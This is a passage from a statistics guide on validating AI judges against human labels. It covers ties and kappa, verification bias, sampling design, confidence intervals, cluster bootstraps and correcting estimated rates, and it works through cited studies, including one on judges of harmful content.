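The explanation is that the kappa includes the cases that people called ties, while the agreement rate leaves them out. This is clear from the paper, which lists the MT-Bench labels as A, B or tie, applies the term "tie-excluded" to the agreement rate but not to kappa, and uses a chance level of one third, which makes sense only with three labels. Zheng and colleagues report 66 percent agreement for GPT-4 with ties included. That gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49, close to the 0.48 that Norman and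 colleagues report for a judge with 85 percent agreement.

Ties account for an estimated 20 of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 17. With a chance level of one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies agreement on about 65 percent of all cases, which is 20 points below the 85 percent agreement when ties are left out. Correcting for chance first gives a similar split. Without ties, the chance level would be one half and kappa would be 0.70, so the correction would account for 15 points and the ties for 22.

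A modest number of ties can produce such a gap. Suppose people call a fifth of the pairs ties and an AI judge never does. If the judge matches the human verdict on 85 percent of the remaining pairs, it agrees with people on 0.8 × 0.85, or 68 percent, of all pairs. Agreement expected by chance is 40 percent, so kappa is 0.47.

RewardBench has no ties, so the gap between agreement rate and kappa there comes only from the correction for chance. GPT-5.4 has an agreement rate of 0.940 and a kappa of 0.879 on it, a gap of only 6 points, as the formula predicts for two equally common labels (2 × 0.940 − 1 = 0.88). Balanced labels lower the chance level, and three equally common labels give a lower chance level than two. Norman and colleagues say that balanced labels raise it, and they use this to explain the larger gap on MT-Bench.

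The advice to report kappa alongside the agreement rate is still sound. But a kappa of 0.48 largely reflects how rarely judges and people agree on ties, and does not mean that most of the 85 percent agreement was luck. Someone who needs a winner for every pair can mostly ignore that weakness. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one, because there may be no difference.

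### Verdicts of "cannot assess"

Some judges can also decline to give a verdict, usually because an answer doesn't contain enough information. People decline too, though more often because the criterion itself is unclear for that case. Rao and Callison-Burch compare three ways of treating these verdicts, using one set of 100 cases:

| | AI judge: met | AI judge: not met | AI judge: cannot assess |
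|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| **Human: not met** | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| **Human: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each treatment answers a different question:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Cases counted | Agreement rate | Kappa | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | How often do they agree when both give a verdict? |
| Count as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | Do they agree on which cases meet the criterion? |
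| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | Do they also agree on which cases nobody can assess? |

Leaving out these cases gives the highest score here, and it can raise a judge's score by much more than this. Judge C, from the section on difficulty, had an agreement rate of 71 percent on the set where only 30 percent of cases were easy. If it declined every hard case, its agreement rate would rise to 98 percent, but it would decide only 30 percent of the cases. The score on the remaining cases describes all cases only if the judge's and the people's decisions to decline are unrelated to how they would have ruled. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want researchers to publish coverage, the share of cases with a verdict, next to every such score. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that declined 40 percent of the cases is not comparable with the same kappa from one that declined 5 percent.

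Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" makes sense when both verdicts lead to the same action, such as giving a student no credit. In the example, it turns ten disagreements into agreements. But it is dangerous when the criterion describes a fault. If the criterion is "contains a false claim", an answer that nobody could check counts as free of false claims.

Keeping a third class preserves the most information. But ordinary kappa then gives a disagreement between "met" and "cannot assess" the same weight as one between "met" and "not met". A weighted kappa can give partial credit for the milder disagreement, though readers need to know the weights to interpret it. Medical researchers face the same choice with inconclusive results. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a test for breast cancer, keeps "suspect" results as a separate class.

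Measured agreement also depends on whether unusable outputs are counted. When Zheng and colleagues tried a small model, Vicuna-13B, as a judge without extra training, between 22.5 and 78.8 percent of its outputs did not follow the required format, depending on the prompt. A score that excluded these outputs would not reflect how often the judge failed to give a usable verdict. The 24 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed varied in how they handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs, and almost never presented their handling as a deliberate choice.

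### Dropping disputed cases

Developers often remove cases on which people disagree, on the grounds that such cases have no correct label. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can remove. Three examiners and 26 AI judges scored the same 15 Thai bar exam answers from 0 to 10, using the same question, official grading rules and model answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for several raters and graded scores. It was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three AI judges that the study examined most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

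Three answers to one question caused almost all of this difference. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the matter. Under the grading rules, a correct answer gets 0 or 1 if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good, but the rules don't specify which applies when that citation is missing. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the AI judges.

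A developer who dropped the three answers could truthfully report that people and AI judges were about equally consistent. But the shorter test would no longer show that the AI judges had taken one side of the dispute. The study's published scores give these average distances between each examiner and the three AI judges, in points:

| Examiner | 3 disputed answers | Other 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
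| A | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The larger panel shows the same pattern. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of 5 or more, and none consistently scored them as A did. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with scores of 1, 5.5 and 0.5.

Removing examiner A instead of the three answers has nearly the same effect, raising the human alpha to 0.76. A majority vote would hide A's view too. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers who choose the judge that agrees most with a panel will tend to get one that shares the majority's reading.

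The study had three disputed answers and one dissenting examiner, so it is weak evidence that AI judges side with majorities in general. The 95 percent confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The study does illustrate well how much deleting a few cases can change the result. A developer has good reason to delete a case if part of the text is missing or the question makes no sense. But if qualified people understand the case and read the rule differently, similar disputes will come up when the judge is in use, so the test should include them. Publishing the score with and without the disputed cases would let readers see the difference.

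### Rechecking only the disagreements

Researchers sometimes keep every case but re-examine those where the AI judge and the human label differ. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of whether models invent code that doesn't exist, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. They then checked every disagreement against the response and the grading rules, and decided on a final label. The judge agreed with the final labels on 94 percent of the responses, with a kappa of 0.91.

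This procedure corrects mistakes in the human labels, but it can only raise the agreement rate, because people recheck just the cases where they disagreed with the judge. Matching labels stay as they are, even if both are wrong. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85 of 100 cases, and the person then switches to the judge's label on 6 of the other 15. Agreement rises to 91 percent, although nobody has checked the 85 matching labels.

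When an expert's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts found it reasonable 75 percent of the time and were willing to change their vote 34 percent of the time. If a third of the disagreements on pairs without ties had become agreements, the agreement rate would have risen from 85 percent to 90 percent. Some of those changes would have corrected careless votes, and others might have come from a persuasive but wrong explanation.

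A fairer check would mix the disagreements with a random sample of agreements and hide the AI judge's verdicts from the reviewer. *Refusing the Impossible* includes a small test that involved no such review. The researchers labelled another feature of 30 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and their labels matched the judge's on 29. This is encouraging, but all 30 responses contained invented code, which made them easier to compare.

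### Verification bias

The most serious distortion arises when people label only the cases a model has already flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy because a screening test was positive, so they learn much less about whether patients with negative results are ill.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scan has a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91 percent, and a specificity of 35/60, or 58 percent. Among all 500, the best estimates are a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 91 percent. A researcher who looked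 only at the people with biopsies would wrongly conclude that the scan rarely misses cancer but often raises false alarms.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns of a related mistake. Using a better reference test for positive cases than for negative ones exaggerates both sensitivity and specificity. An AI developer could do the same by sending flagged messages to experts and the rest to hurried crowd workers.

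### Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI judges of harmful content do little better than chance under realistic conditions. The researchers tried to provoke four open-weight models into harmful answers and collected the outputs. An automatic judge, a version of StrongREJECT, scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those above 0.5. The researchers explain that most of the other outputs were refusals or irrelevant text, and that labelling them would have used up the budget without revealing many disagreements.

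People labelled 6,642 outputs that the automatic judge had flagged, and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. About 22 percent were therefore harmful, and nearly four in five flags were false alarms. The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78 percent as harmful and 22 percent as harmless.

The researchers then drew a balanced set of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and prompting method, and tested four other judges on it. Guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57 percent according to the paper's text and 53 percent according to a figure caption. Changing the score at which a judge calls an output harmful would not have helped much. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the judges, JailJudge, scored a harmful output higher than a harmless one between 48 and 64 percent of the time, depending on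 the prompting method.

Part of the disagreement may come from the labelling rule. People marked an output as harmful if the model had at least partly complied with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with some of those labels even if it read the outputs correctly.

The paper blames the low accuracy on differences between these outputs and the ones that developers had used to validate the judges. That may well be part of the reason, but the way the researchers selected the outputs could produce the same result by itself. Imagine 10,300 outputs, of which 300 are harmful. A filter flags 280 of the harmful outputs and 1,000 of the harmless ones, so 22 percent of its flags are right, as in the study. Judge E catches 95 percent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones, which gives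 it a balanced accuracy of 0.925. But most of its false alarms are on the same outputs as the filter's:

| | All outputs | Outputs flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 280 |
| Harmful and caught by judge E | 285 | 266 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless but flagged by judge E | 1,000 | 810 |
| Judge E's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge E's specificity | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Judge E's balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.57 |

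If people labelled only the flagged outputs and the researchers then balanced them, judge E would be right 57 percent of the time. Balancing equalises the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, but the harmless ones are still those the filter wrongly flagged. If judge E's false alarms were independent of the filter's, it would flag only 100 of the 1,000 harmless outputs in the right-hand column, and its balanced accuracy there would also be 0.925.

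The study's data suggest that judges share errors. For each of the four judges, the researchers measured accuracy on the outputs that the other three had all misclassified. Three of the judges scored between 0.17 and 0.30 on these outputs, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 on the full balanced set. If their errors had been unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Jain and colleagues found a similar overlap among judges of programming feedback.

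The flagged outputs are still the right sample for some purposes. They show how often the automatic judge's flags are correct, and this is enough to establish that counting flags greatly exaggerates how often models produce harmful content. They also show that these four judges would be little help in double-checking the flags. But they can't show how accurate the judges are across all outputs, so they don't contradict the high agreement that earlier studies found on unfiltered cases.

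### Correcting for verification bias

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed what became the standard correction. It requires human labels for some of the unflagged cases as well as the flagged ones. Let F be the number of flagged cases and a the share of the labelled flagged cases that people call positive. Let U be the number of unflagged cases and b the share of the labelled unflagged cases that people call positive. Then the whole set contains about F × a positive cases that the filter flagged and U × b that it missed, and

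sensitivity = Fa / (Fa + Ub)

specificity = U(1 − b) / [U(1 − b) + F(1 − a)].

In the cancer example, a is 50/75 and b is 5/40. The scan found about 100 × 50/75, or 67, of the people with cancer and missed about 400 × 5/40, or 50. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67/(67 + 50), or 57 percent.

The same reweighting works for another judge on the same cases. Judge E's specificity is 0.19 on the harmless outputs that the filter flagged and 0.979 on the rest. The flagged outputs make up a tenth of all harmless outputs, so the overall specificity is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.979, or 0.90.

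The correction assumes that, among cases with the same verdict from the filter, whether a case is labelled does not depend on whether it is really positive. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged cases guarantees this. Without a random sample, the assumption can fail badly. For example, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, extended the method to three screening tests for prostate cancer, using data from 403 men. Doctors advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a suspicious area on his scan. The method has to estimate from this one unrepresentative man how many of the other 220 had cancer. Day and colleagues recommend that future studies verify a random share of the people who test negative.

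*A Coin Flip for Safety* has no labels for unflagged outputs, so nobody can apply the correction to its results. Most of these labels would be "harmless", as the researchers say, but they are needed to estimate specificity, and a fairly small sample would be enough. In the example, 300 randomly chosen unflagged outputs would include about six false alarms by judge E, enough to show that its specificity on unflagged outputs is close to 0.98. Running judge E on all 9,020 unflagged outputs would help even without human labels. It would flag only 209 of them, so it could raise at most 209 false alarms there.

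Sensitivity is much harder to estimate, because a good filter misses few positive cases and a small sample may contain none of those it missed. Cronin and Vickers show that the correction then becomes unstable. In their cancer example, finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 biopsied people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57 to 77 percent. Finding 1 would raise it to 87 percent, and finding none to 100 percent.

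The filter in the example has the same problem. Of the 9,020 outputs it doesn't flag, 20 are harmful, so a random sample of 500 unflagged outputs would contain about one harmful output. The filter's true sensitivity is 93 percent, but the estimate would be 100 percent if the sample contained no harmful outputs, and 94, 89 or 84 percent if it contained one, two or three.

### Keeping the most judgeable cases

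*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes a new test set, ReliableBench, meant to make safety tests more reliable. The study's harmful requests covered 100 behaviours, meaning specific harmful things a model might be asked to do. The researchers ranked the behaviours by the judges' average accuracy on them and kept the top 41. Average accuracy on those 41 was 70 percent.

Some of this improvement is real if judges find certain behaviours easier, and a test limited to those behaviours could give a more trustworthy comparison of models. But some of it is luck, because the researchers used the same accuracy figures to choose the behaviours and to report the gain. With 2,746 outputs and 100 behaviours, there are about 27 outputs per behaviour. By a rough calculation, if the judges were 57 percent accurate on every behaviour, the 41 with the highest measured accuracy would still average 4 to 9 points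 above that by chance. The figure is 4 if the four judges err independently and 9 if they all err on the same outputs. The evidence of shared errors suggests that it is in the upper part of that range.

Even the real part of the gain is not evidence that the judges improved, since they are as accurate as before on the other 59 behaviours. The paper warns that safety tests may already favour harms that are easy to classify over subtler ones, and ReliableBench would strengthen that tendency.

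The researchers also built a set, JudgeStressTest, in the opposite way, from 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. The judges' average accuracy on it therefore cannot exceed 25 percent, compared with 70 percent on the other set, although the judges and the labels are the same. To find out how much of the 70 percent would remain on outputs not used for selection, the researchers could choose the behaviours using half of the outputs and measure accuracy on the other half.

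## How many cases to test and how to draw them

The correction for verification bias depended on a random sample of the unflagged cases. Similarly, a score on any test set is good evidence about other cases only if the tester knows how likely each case was to be sampled.

### Four kinds of sample

Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 messages and wants to know how often its screening judge would agree with a person about them.

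| Sample | How the tester draws it | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every message in the log the same chance | The whole log |
| Stratified | Sorts the log into kinds of message (strata) and draws at random from each | Each kind, and the whole log after weighting each kind by its share |
| Enriched | Adds extra cases of a rare or difficult kind | The whole log, if the extra cases are a random draw from a kind whose share is known; otherwise only the cases tested |
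| Convenience | Takes whatever is at hand, such as published scenarios or messages that users reported | Only the cases tested |

A stratified sample can be much more efficient than a random one. The screening judge from earlier sections has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and 1 percent of the messages are harmful. It flags 10,800 messages, of which 900 are harmful, and passes 89,200, of which 100 are harmful. Running the judge on the whole log is cheap, so the company knows how many messages are flagged and how many are passed before people label any.

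If people label 250 random messages from each group, they will agree with the judge on about 8.3 percent of the flagged ones and 99.9 percent of the others. The unweighted average, 54 percent, describes neither the log nor anything else of interest. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives the right answer:

0.108 × 0.083 + 0.892 × 0.999 = 0.90.

The standard error of a weighted estimate is the square root of the sum, over all groups, of W²a(1 − a)/n, where W is the group's share of the log, a is the agreement rate in the group and n is the number of labelled cases from it. Here the standard error is about 0.27 percentage points, compared with 1.34 points for a simple random sample of 500. Sorting the messages into a group where the judge is nearly always wrong and one where it is nearly always right makes the error smaller. The sample is much less useful for estimating sensitivity,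 because three times out of four the 250 unflagged messages would include none of the 100 harmful ones the judge missed.

Test results can be weighted to reflect ordinary use only when the share of each kind of case is known. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests how well models know 30 languages. In one task, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences and kept only those that fooled at least two models on a fixed panel. The two best models judged about 68 percent of them correctly, and most models did about as well as guessing. Two of the panel's models were among the worst, as one would expect when sentences are selected for fooling the panel. The scores are useful for ranking models on hard sentences within a language, but they can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary text because nobody knows how often such sentences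 occur there.

### Reweighting a balanced sample

*M-GATE* also includes a translation task with a more conventional validation study. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three AI judges score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips. Most round trips in normal use score near the top of the scale, but Burkert and colleagues drew the 300 in equal numbers from four bands of the judges' average score.

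The study reports how often two people, or two judges, gave scores within one point of each other in each band. The third column below is hypothetical, but the researchers could count the real shares because the judges score every round trip.

| Judges' average score | Share of the sample | Hypothetical share in use | Two people within a point | Two judges within a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 25% | 5% | 83% | 96% |
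| 2 to 3 | 25% | 10% | 68% | 88% |
| 3 to 4 | 25% | 15% | 76% | 85% |
| 4 to 5 | 25% | 70% | 91% | 99% |

In the balanced sample, two people were within a point of each other 79 percent of the time. With the hypothetical shares, this would be

0.05 × 83 + 0.10 × 68 + 0.15 × 76 + 0.70 × 91 = 86 percent.

For two judges, the figure would rise from 92 to 96 percent. By this measure, Burkert and colleagues are right that the balanced sample is a more stringent test than normal use.

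However, balancing the sample probably raised their main result, a correlation of 0.78 between the judges' and the linguists' average scores. As with the moral scenarios, a wider spread of cases gives a higher correlation. The judges' scores have a standard deviation of about 1.15 points when spread evenly over the four bands, but about 0.91 with the hypothetical shares. If the linguists' scores followed the judges' scores as closely as before, the correlation would drop to about 0.70. The drop might be smaller in practice, because people are more consistent about very good translations than about mediocre ones.

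Weights also can't correct for kinds of case that had no chance of selection. The 300 round trips covered 12 target languages, chosen for variety from the 29. The result may also hold for the other 17, because the judges compare only English with English, and the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 for languages with much, some and little training data. But extending the result to them depends on this reasoning about how the judges work, and can't be justified by a calculation from the sample alone.

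### The precision of an agreement rate

Even a perfectly random sample gives an uncertain score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard method for such intervals, which starts by adding two successes and two failures to the data. With 90 matches in 100 cases, this gives an adjusted rate of 92/104, or 0.885. The 95 percent confidence interval is then

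0.885 ± 1.96 × √(0.885 × 0.115 / 104),

or 82 to 95 percent. The same agreement rate is more informative when it comes from more cases:

| Random cases | Matches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. A hundred cases are enough to show that a judge is much better than guessing, but not to distinguish a judge with 88 percent agreement from one with 92 percent.

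Testing two AI judges on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one judge matches people on 270 of 300 cases and another on 258. If each judge saw a separate set of cases, the difference of 4 points would have a margin of error of about 5.2 points. If both saw the same cases, only the cases where exactly one judge matched people affect the difference. With 24 such cases in favour of the first judge and 12 in favour of the second, the margin is 3.9 points, just small enough for the interval to exclude zero.

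Even a perfect score has a margin of error. If a judge disagrees with people on a share x of all cases, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 random cases is (1 − x)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when x is 0.99 percent. A tester who finds no disagreement in 300 random cases can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a disagreement rate above about 1 percent. A judge with a 1 percent rate would still disagree with people on about 10,000 of a million cases. When a test finds no disagreements, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 random cases without a disagreement.

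A judge needs a true disagreement rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. A judge with a true rate of 0.5 percent would have a 78 percent chance of disagreeing at least once in 300 cases, and one disagreement raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

### How few rare cases a random sample contains

These intervals describe overall agreement. For a judge that looks for something rare, sensitivity is often more important, and it depends only on the positive cases:

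| Base rate | Random cases | Expected positive cases | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |

If a random sample of 1,000 messages contains 10 harmful ones and the judge catches nine, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from about 57 to 100 percent. The same sample estimates specificity to within a couple of percentage points. To get 100 harmful messages at a base rate of 1 percent, people would have to label about 10,000 messages.

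Enrichment is the usual solution, but the source of the extra cases can affect the results. Adding only harmful messages that the judge flagged would bring back verification bias. Messages written by the testers may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. A second filter that works differently from the judge can find some of the harmful messages the judge missed, provided that people also label a random sample of the messages that neither flagged.

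### Scenarios are a sample too

Studies of moral judgment often report the number of participants more prominently than the number of scenarios. But when the goal is to predict how a judge will do on new scenarios, the scenarios tested are also a sample, and often a small one.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers who showed people a list of words treated the people as a sample from a larger population, but treated the words as if no others existed. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that this leads researchers to find effects that may not recur with different words, faces or therapists. In the simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson), the false positive rate was in extreme cases at least ten times what was intended. *Treating stimuli as a random factor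 in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between stimuli at the same time.

The effect on an agreement rate is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI judge gives one verdict on each scenario, and on average 80 percent of people agree with it. The share varies between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, because most people side with the judge on some scenarios and against it on others. With s scenarios and r people per scenario, the squared standard error is

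0.25² / s + (0.80 × 0.20 − 0.25²) / (s × r).

This ignores lasting differences between people, such as some being stricter than others. The margins of error are:

| Scenarios | People per scenario | Human verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±11.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | ±11.0 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±3.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.8 points |

Asking a thousand people instead of ten about the same 20 scenarios reduces the margin of error by less than a point. The extra people make it very clear what the public thinks of those 20 scenarios but reveal almost nothing about any others. A researcher who wrongly treated the 20,000 verdicts as independent would report a margin of about ±0.6 points. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit for experiments in which everyone responds to the same stimuli. Adding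 participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a maximum, which may be low if there are few stimuli.

By this standard, the studies of moral judgment covered earlier are smaller than their numbers of participants suggest. Three of them collected verdicts from 132 to 940 people but used only 20 to 60 scenarios. None of the three used a random sample of the moral questions people face, so the real uncertainty is larger than any formula gives. Repeating a study with new people and the same scenarios would not reduce this uncertainty. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore argues that a replication should use a new sample of stimuli, and often a larger one.

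Generating variations by computer doesn't make up for having few underlying cases. Liu and colleagues, who tested medical chatbots, produced 3.2 million prompts by combining 37 disorders, 79 topics patients might ask about, 518 invented patients and 48 writing styles. The topics came from focus groups and interviews with 20 people. This set is good for measuring the effect of writing style because the same question appears in many styles. But for estimating how a chatbot would do on other disorders, the sample size is closer to 37 than to 3.2 million.

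The results in that study also depended on the choice of AI judge. OLMo's judgments showed that chatbots recommended seeing a doctor more often when the question lacked detail, while Qwen's judgments of the same answers showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant, which meant that each judge would probably give a similar result on more prompts of the same sort, but not that another judge would.

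### The cluster bootstrap

The formula for scenarios works for a simple average. For kappa, a correlation or a difference between judges, resampling is usually an easier way to estimate the uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap draws verdicts from the data at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original data, then recalculates the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

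This goes wrong when several verdicts concern the same scenario, because verdicts on one scenario tend to resemble each other. Every resample will contain some verdicts on nearly every scenario, so the results hardly vary. A cluster bootstrap draws whole scenarios instead:

1. Draw scenarios at random with replacement, as many as the original number. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
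2. Include every verdict on each drawn scenario, as many times as the scenario was drawn.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend this for AI judges that apply several criteria to each answer. If a judge misreads an answer, it may get many of the criteria wrong at once. Suppose a judge and a person each give 10 verdicts on each of 100 answers and agree on 90 percent of them. If agreement on one criterion has a correlation of 0.3 with agreement on another for the same answer, the 1,000 verdicts are worth only about

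1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270

independent ones. The margin of error is then 3.6 points, not 1.9. Rao and Callison-Burch add that testers can also resample criteria within each answer, and that the resampling should match the reported figure. A kappa averaged over criteria, for example, calls for resampling whole criteria.

Clusters are easy to miss. In *M-GATE*, Burkert and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.82 for the correlation of 0.78, based on resampling the 300 round trips one by one. But many of the round trips share a sentence, because the task uses the same 100 English sentences for every language and model. If the judges misunderstand an idiom, they may misjudge it in several languages. Resampling English sentences would probably give a wider interval. The researchers do account for clusters elsewhere, for example by resampling models instead of treating several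 settings of one model as independent.

A cluster bootstrap does not correct for a small or unrepresentative set of scenarios. With only 20 scenarios, its confidence interval is unreliable and tends to be slightly too narrow. Resampling also cannot add kinds of scenarios that the tester left out.

### Correcting a rate that an AI judge estimated

Many developers test an AI judge because they want to use it to measure something else, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable. An earlier section gave the formula for how an imperfect judge distorts this share. Solving it for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

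true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and marks 60 percent of the answers as acceptable, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50 percent. If 500 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the judge accepts 450 of those and 150 of the other 500, for a total of 600, or 60 percent. This judge overstates the share of acceptable answers when the true share is below 75 percent and understates it when the true share is higher.

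The correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set, meaning cases that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of these estimates in the confidence interval. Let θ be the corrected rate, p the observed rate among n answers, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers in the calibration set. The squared standard error is approximately

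[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²,

where J is again sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example, with 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable ones, the interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. A developer who ignored the judge's errors would report 57 to 63 percent, a much narrower interval that leaves out the true value. In 10,000 simulated runs with these error rates, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected one contained it about 95 percent of the time.

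Having the judge mark an unlimited number of answers would shrink the margin in the example only from about 10 points to 9, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. At an observed rate of 60 percent, an interval 10 points wide would take roughly 640 labels. Lee and colleagues mention 200 labels as enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example has an observed rate of 30 percent, where the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

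How people spend those labels also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind, followed by more labels for the kind that adds more uncertainty. For judges with fairly small error rates, the best ratio of unacceptable to acceptable answers is approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

With the example's error rates and an observed rate of 30 percent, this comes to about four unacceptable answers for each acceptable one. Reaching that ratio can take a lot of labelling, since nobody knows whether an answer is acceptable until a person has labelled it.

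### When counting human labels is better

A developer with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and report the share of acceptable answers in a random sample of 200. In the example, this would give a margin of about 7 points, narrower than the 9 points from the corrected judge with unlimited answers. A mediocre judge can therefore make the estimate less precise, even after a valid correction.

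Lee and colleagues work out when correcting an AI judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate of a rate than counting cases directly in a random sample. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.854. If both are 0.9, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the true rate is between 17 and 83 percent. For a violation that occurs in 1 percent of answers, direct counting is far more precise than correcting the verdicts of such a judge.

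The researchers estimated the error rates of seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier set, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough. The corrected intervals for six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena contained the true values 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

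### Calibrating at a different base rate

Unlike the alternatives, the Rogan and Gladen correction remains valid when the calibration set and the new answers have different base rates, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A developer can therefore calibrate on a deliberately balanced set.

A simpler method is to measure how much the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the human rate on the calibration set, and subtract that gap from the judge's rate on the new answers. Suppose 75 percent of the answers in the calibration set are acceptable. The judge in the example accepts 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75 percent of them, so the gap is zero. If only half of the new answers are acceptable, the judge will accept 60 percent of them. The simpler method will leave that figure unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen formula will give the correct 50 percent. Lee and colleagues found the same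 pattern in simulations that varied the calibration set's base rate from 25 to 75 percent.

The condition about sensitivity and specificity is hard to meet because both change with the kinds of case in each category, as the section on difficulty showed. The next section covers what happens when they change.

### Sharing one calibration set between models

Calibrating a judge once and using it to compare many models would save a lot of labelling. This works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, as Collot and colleagues also assumed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for AI models.

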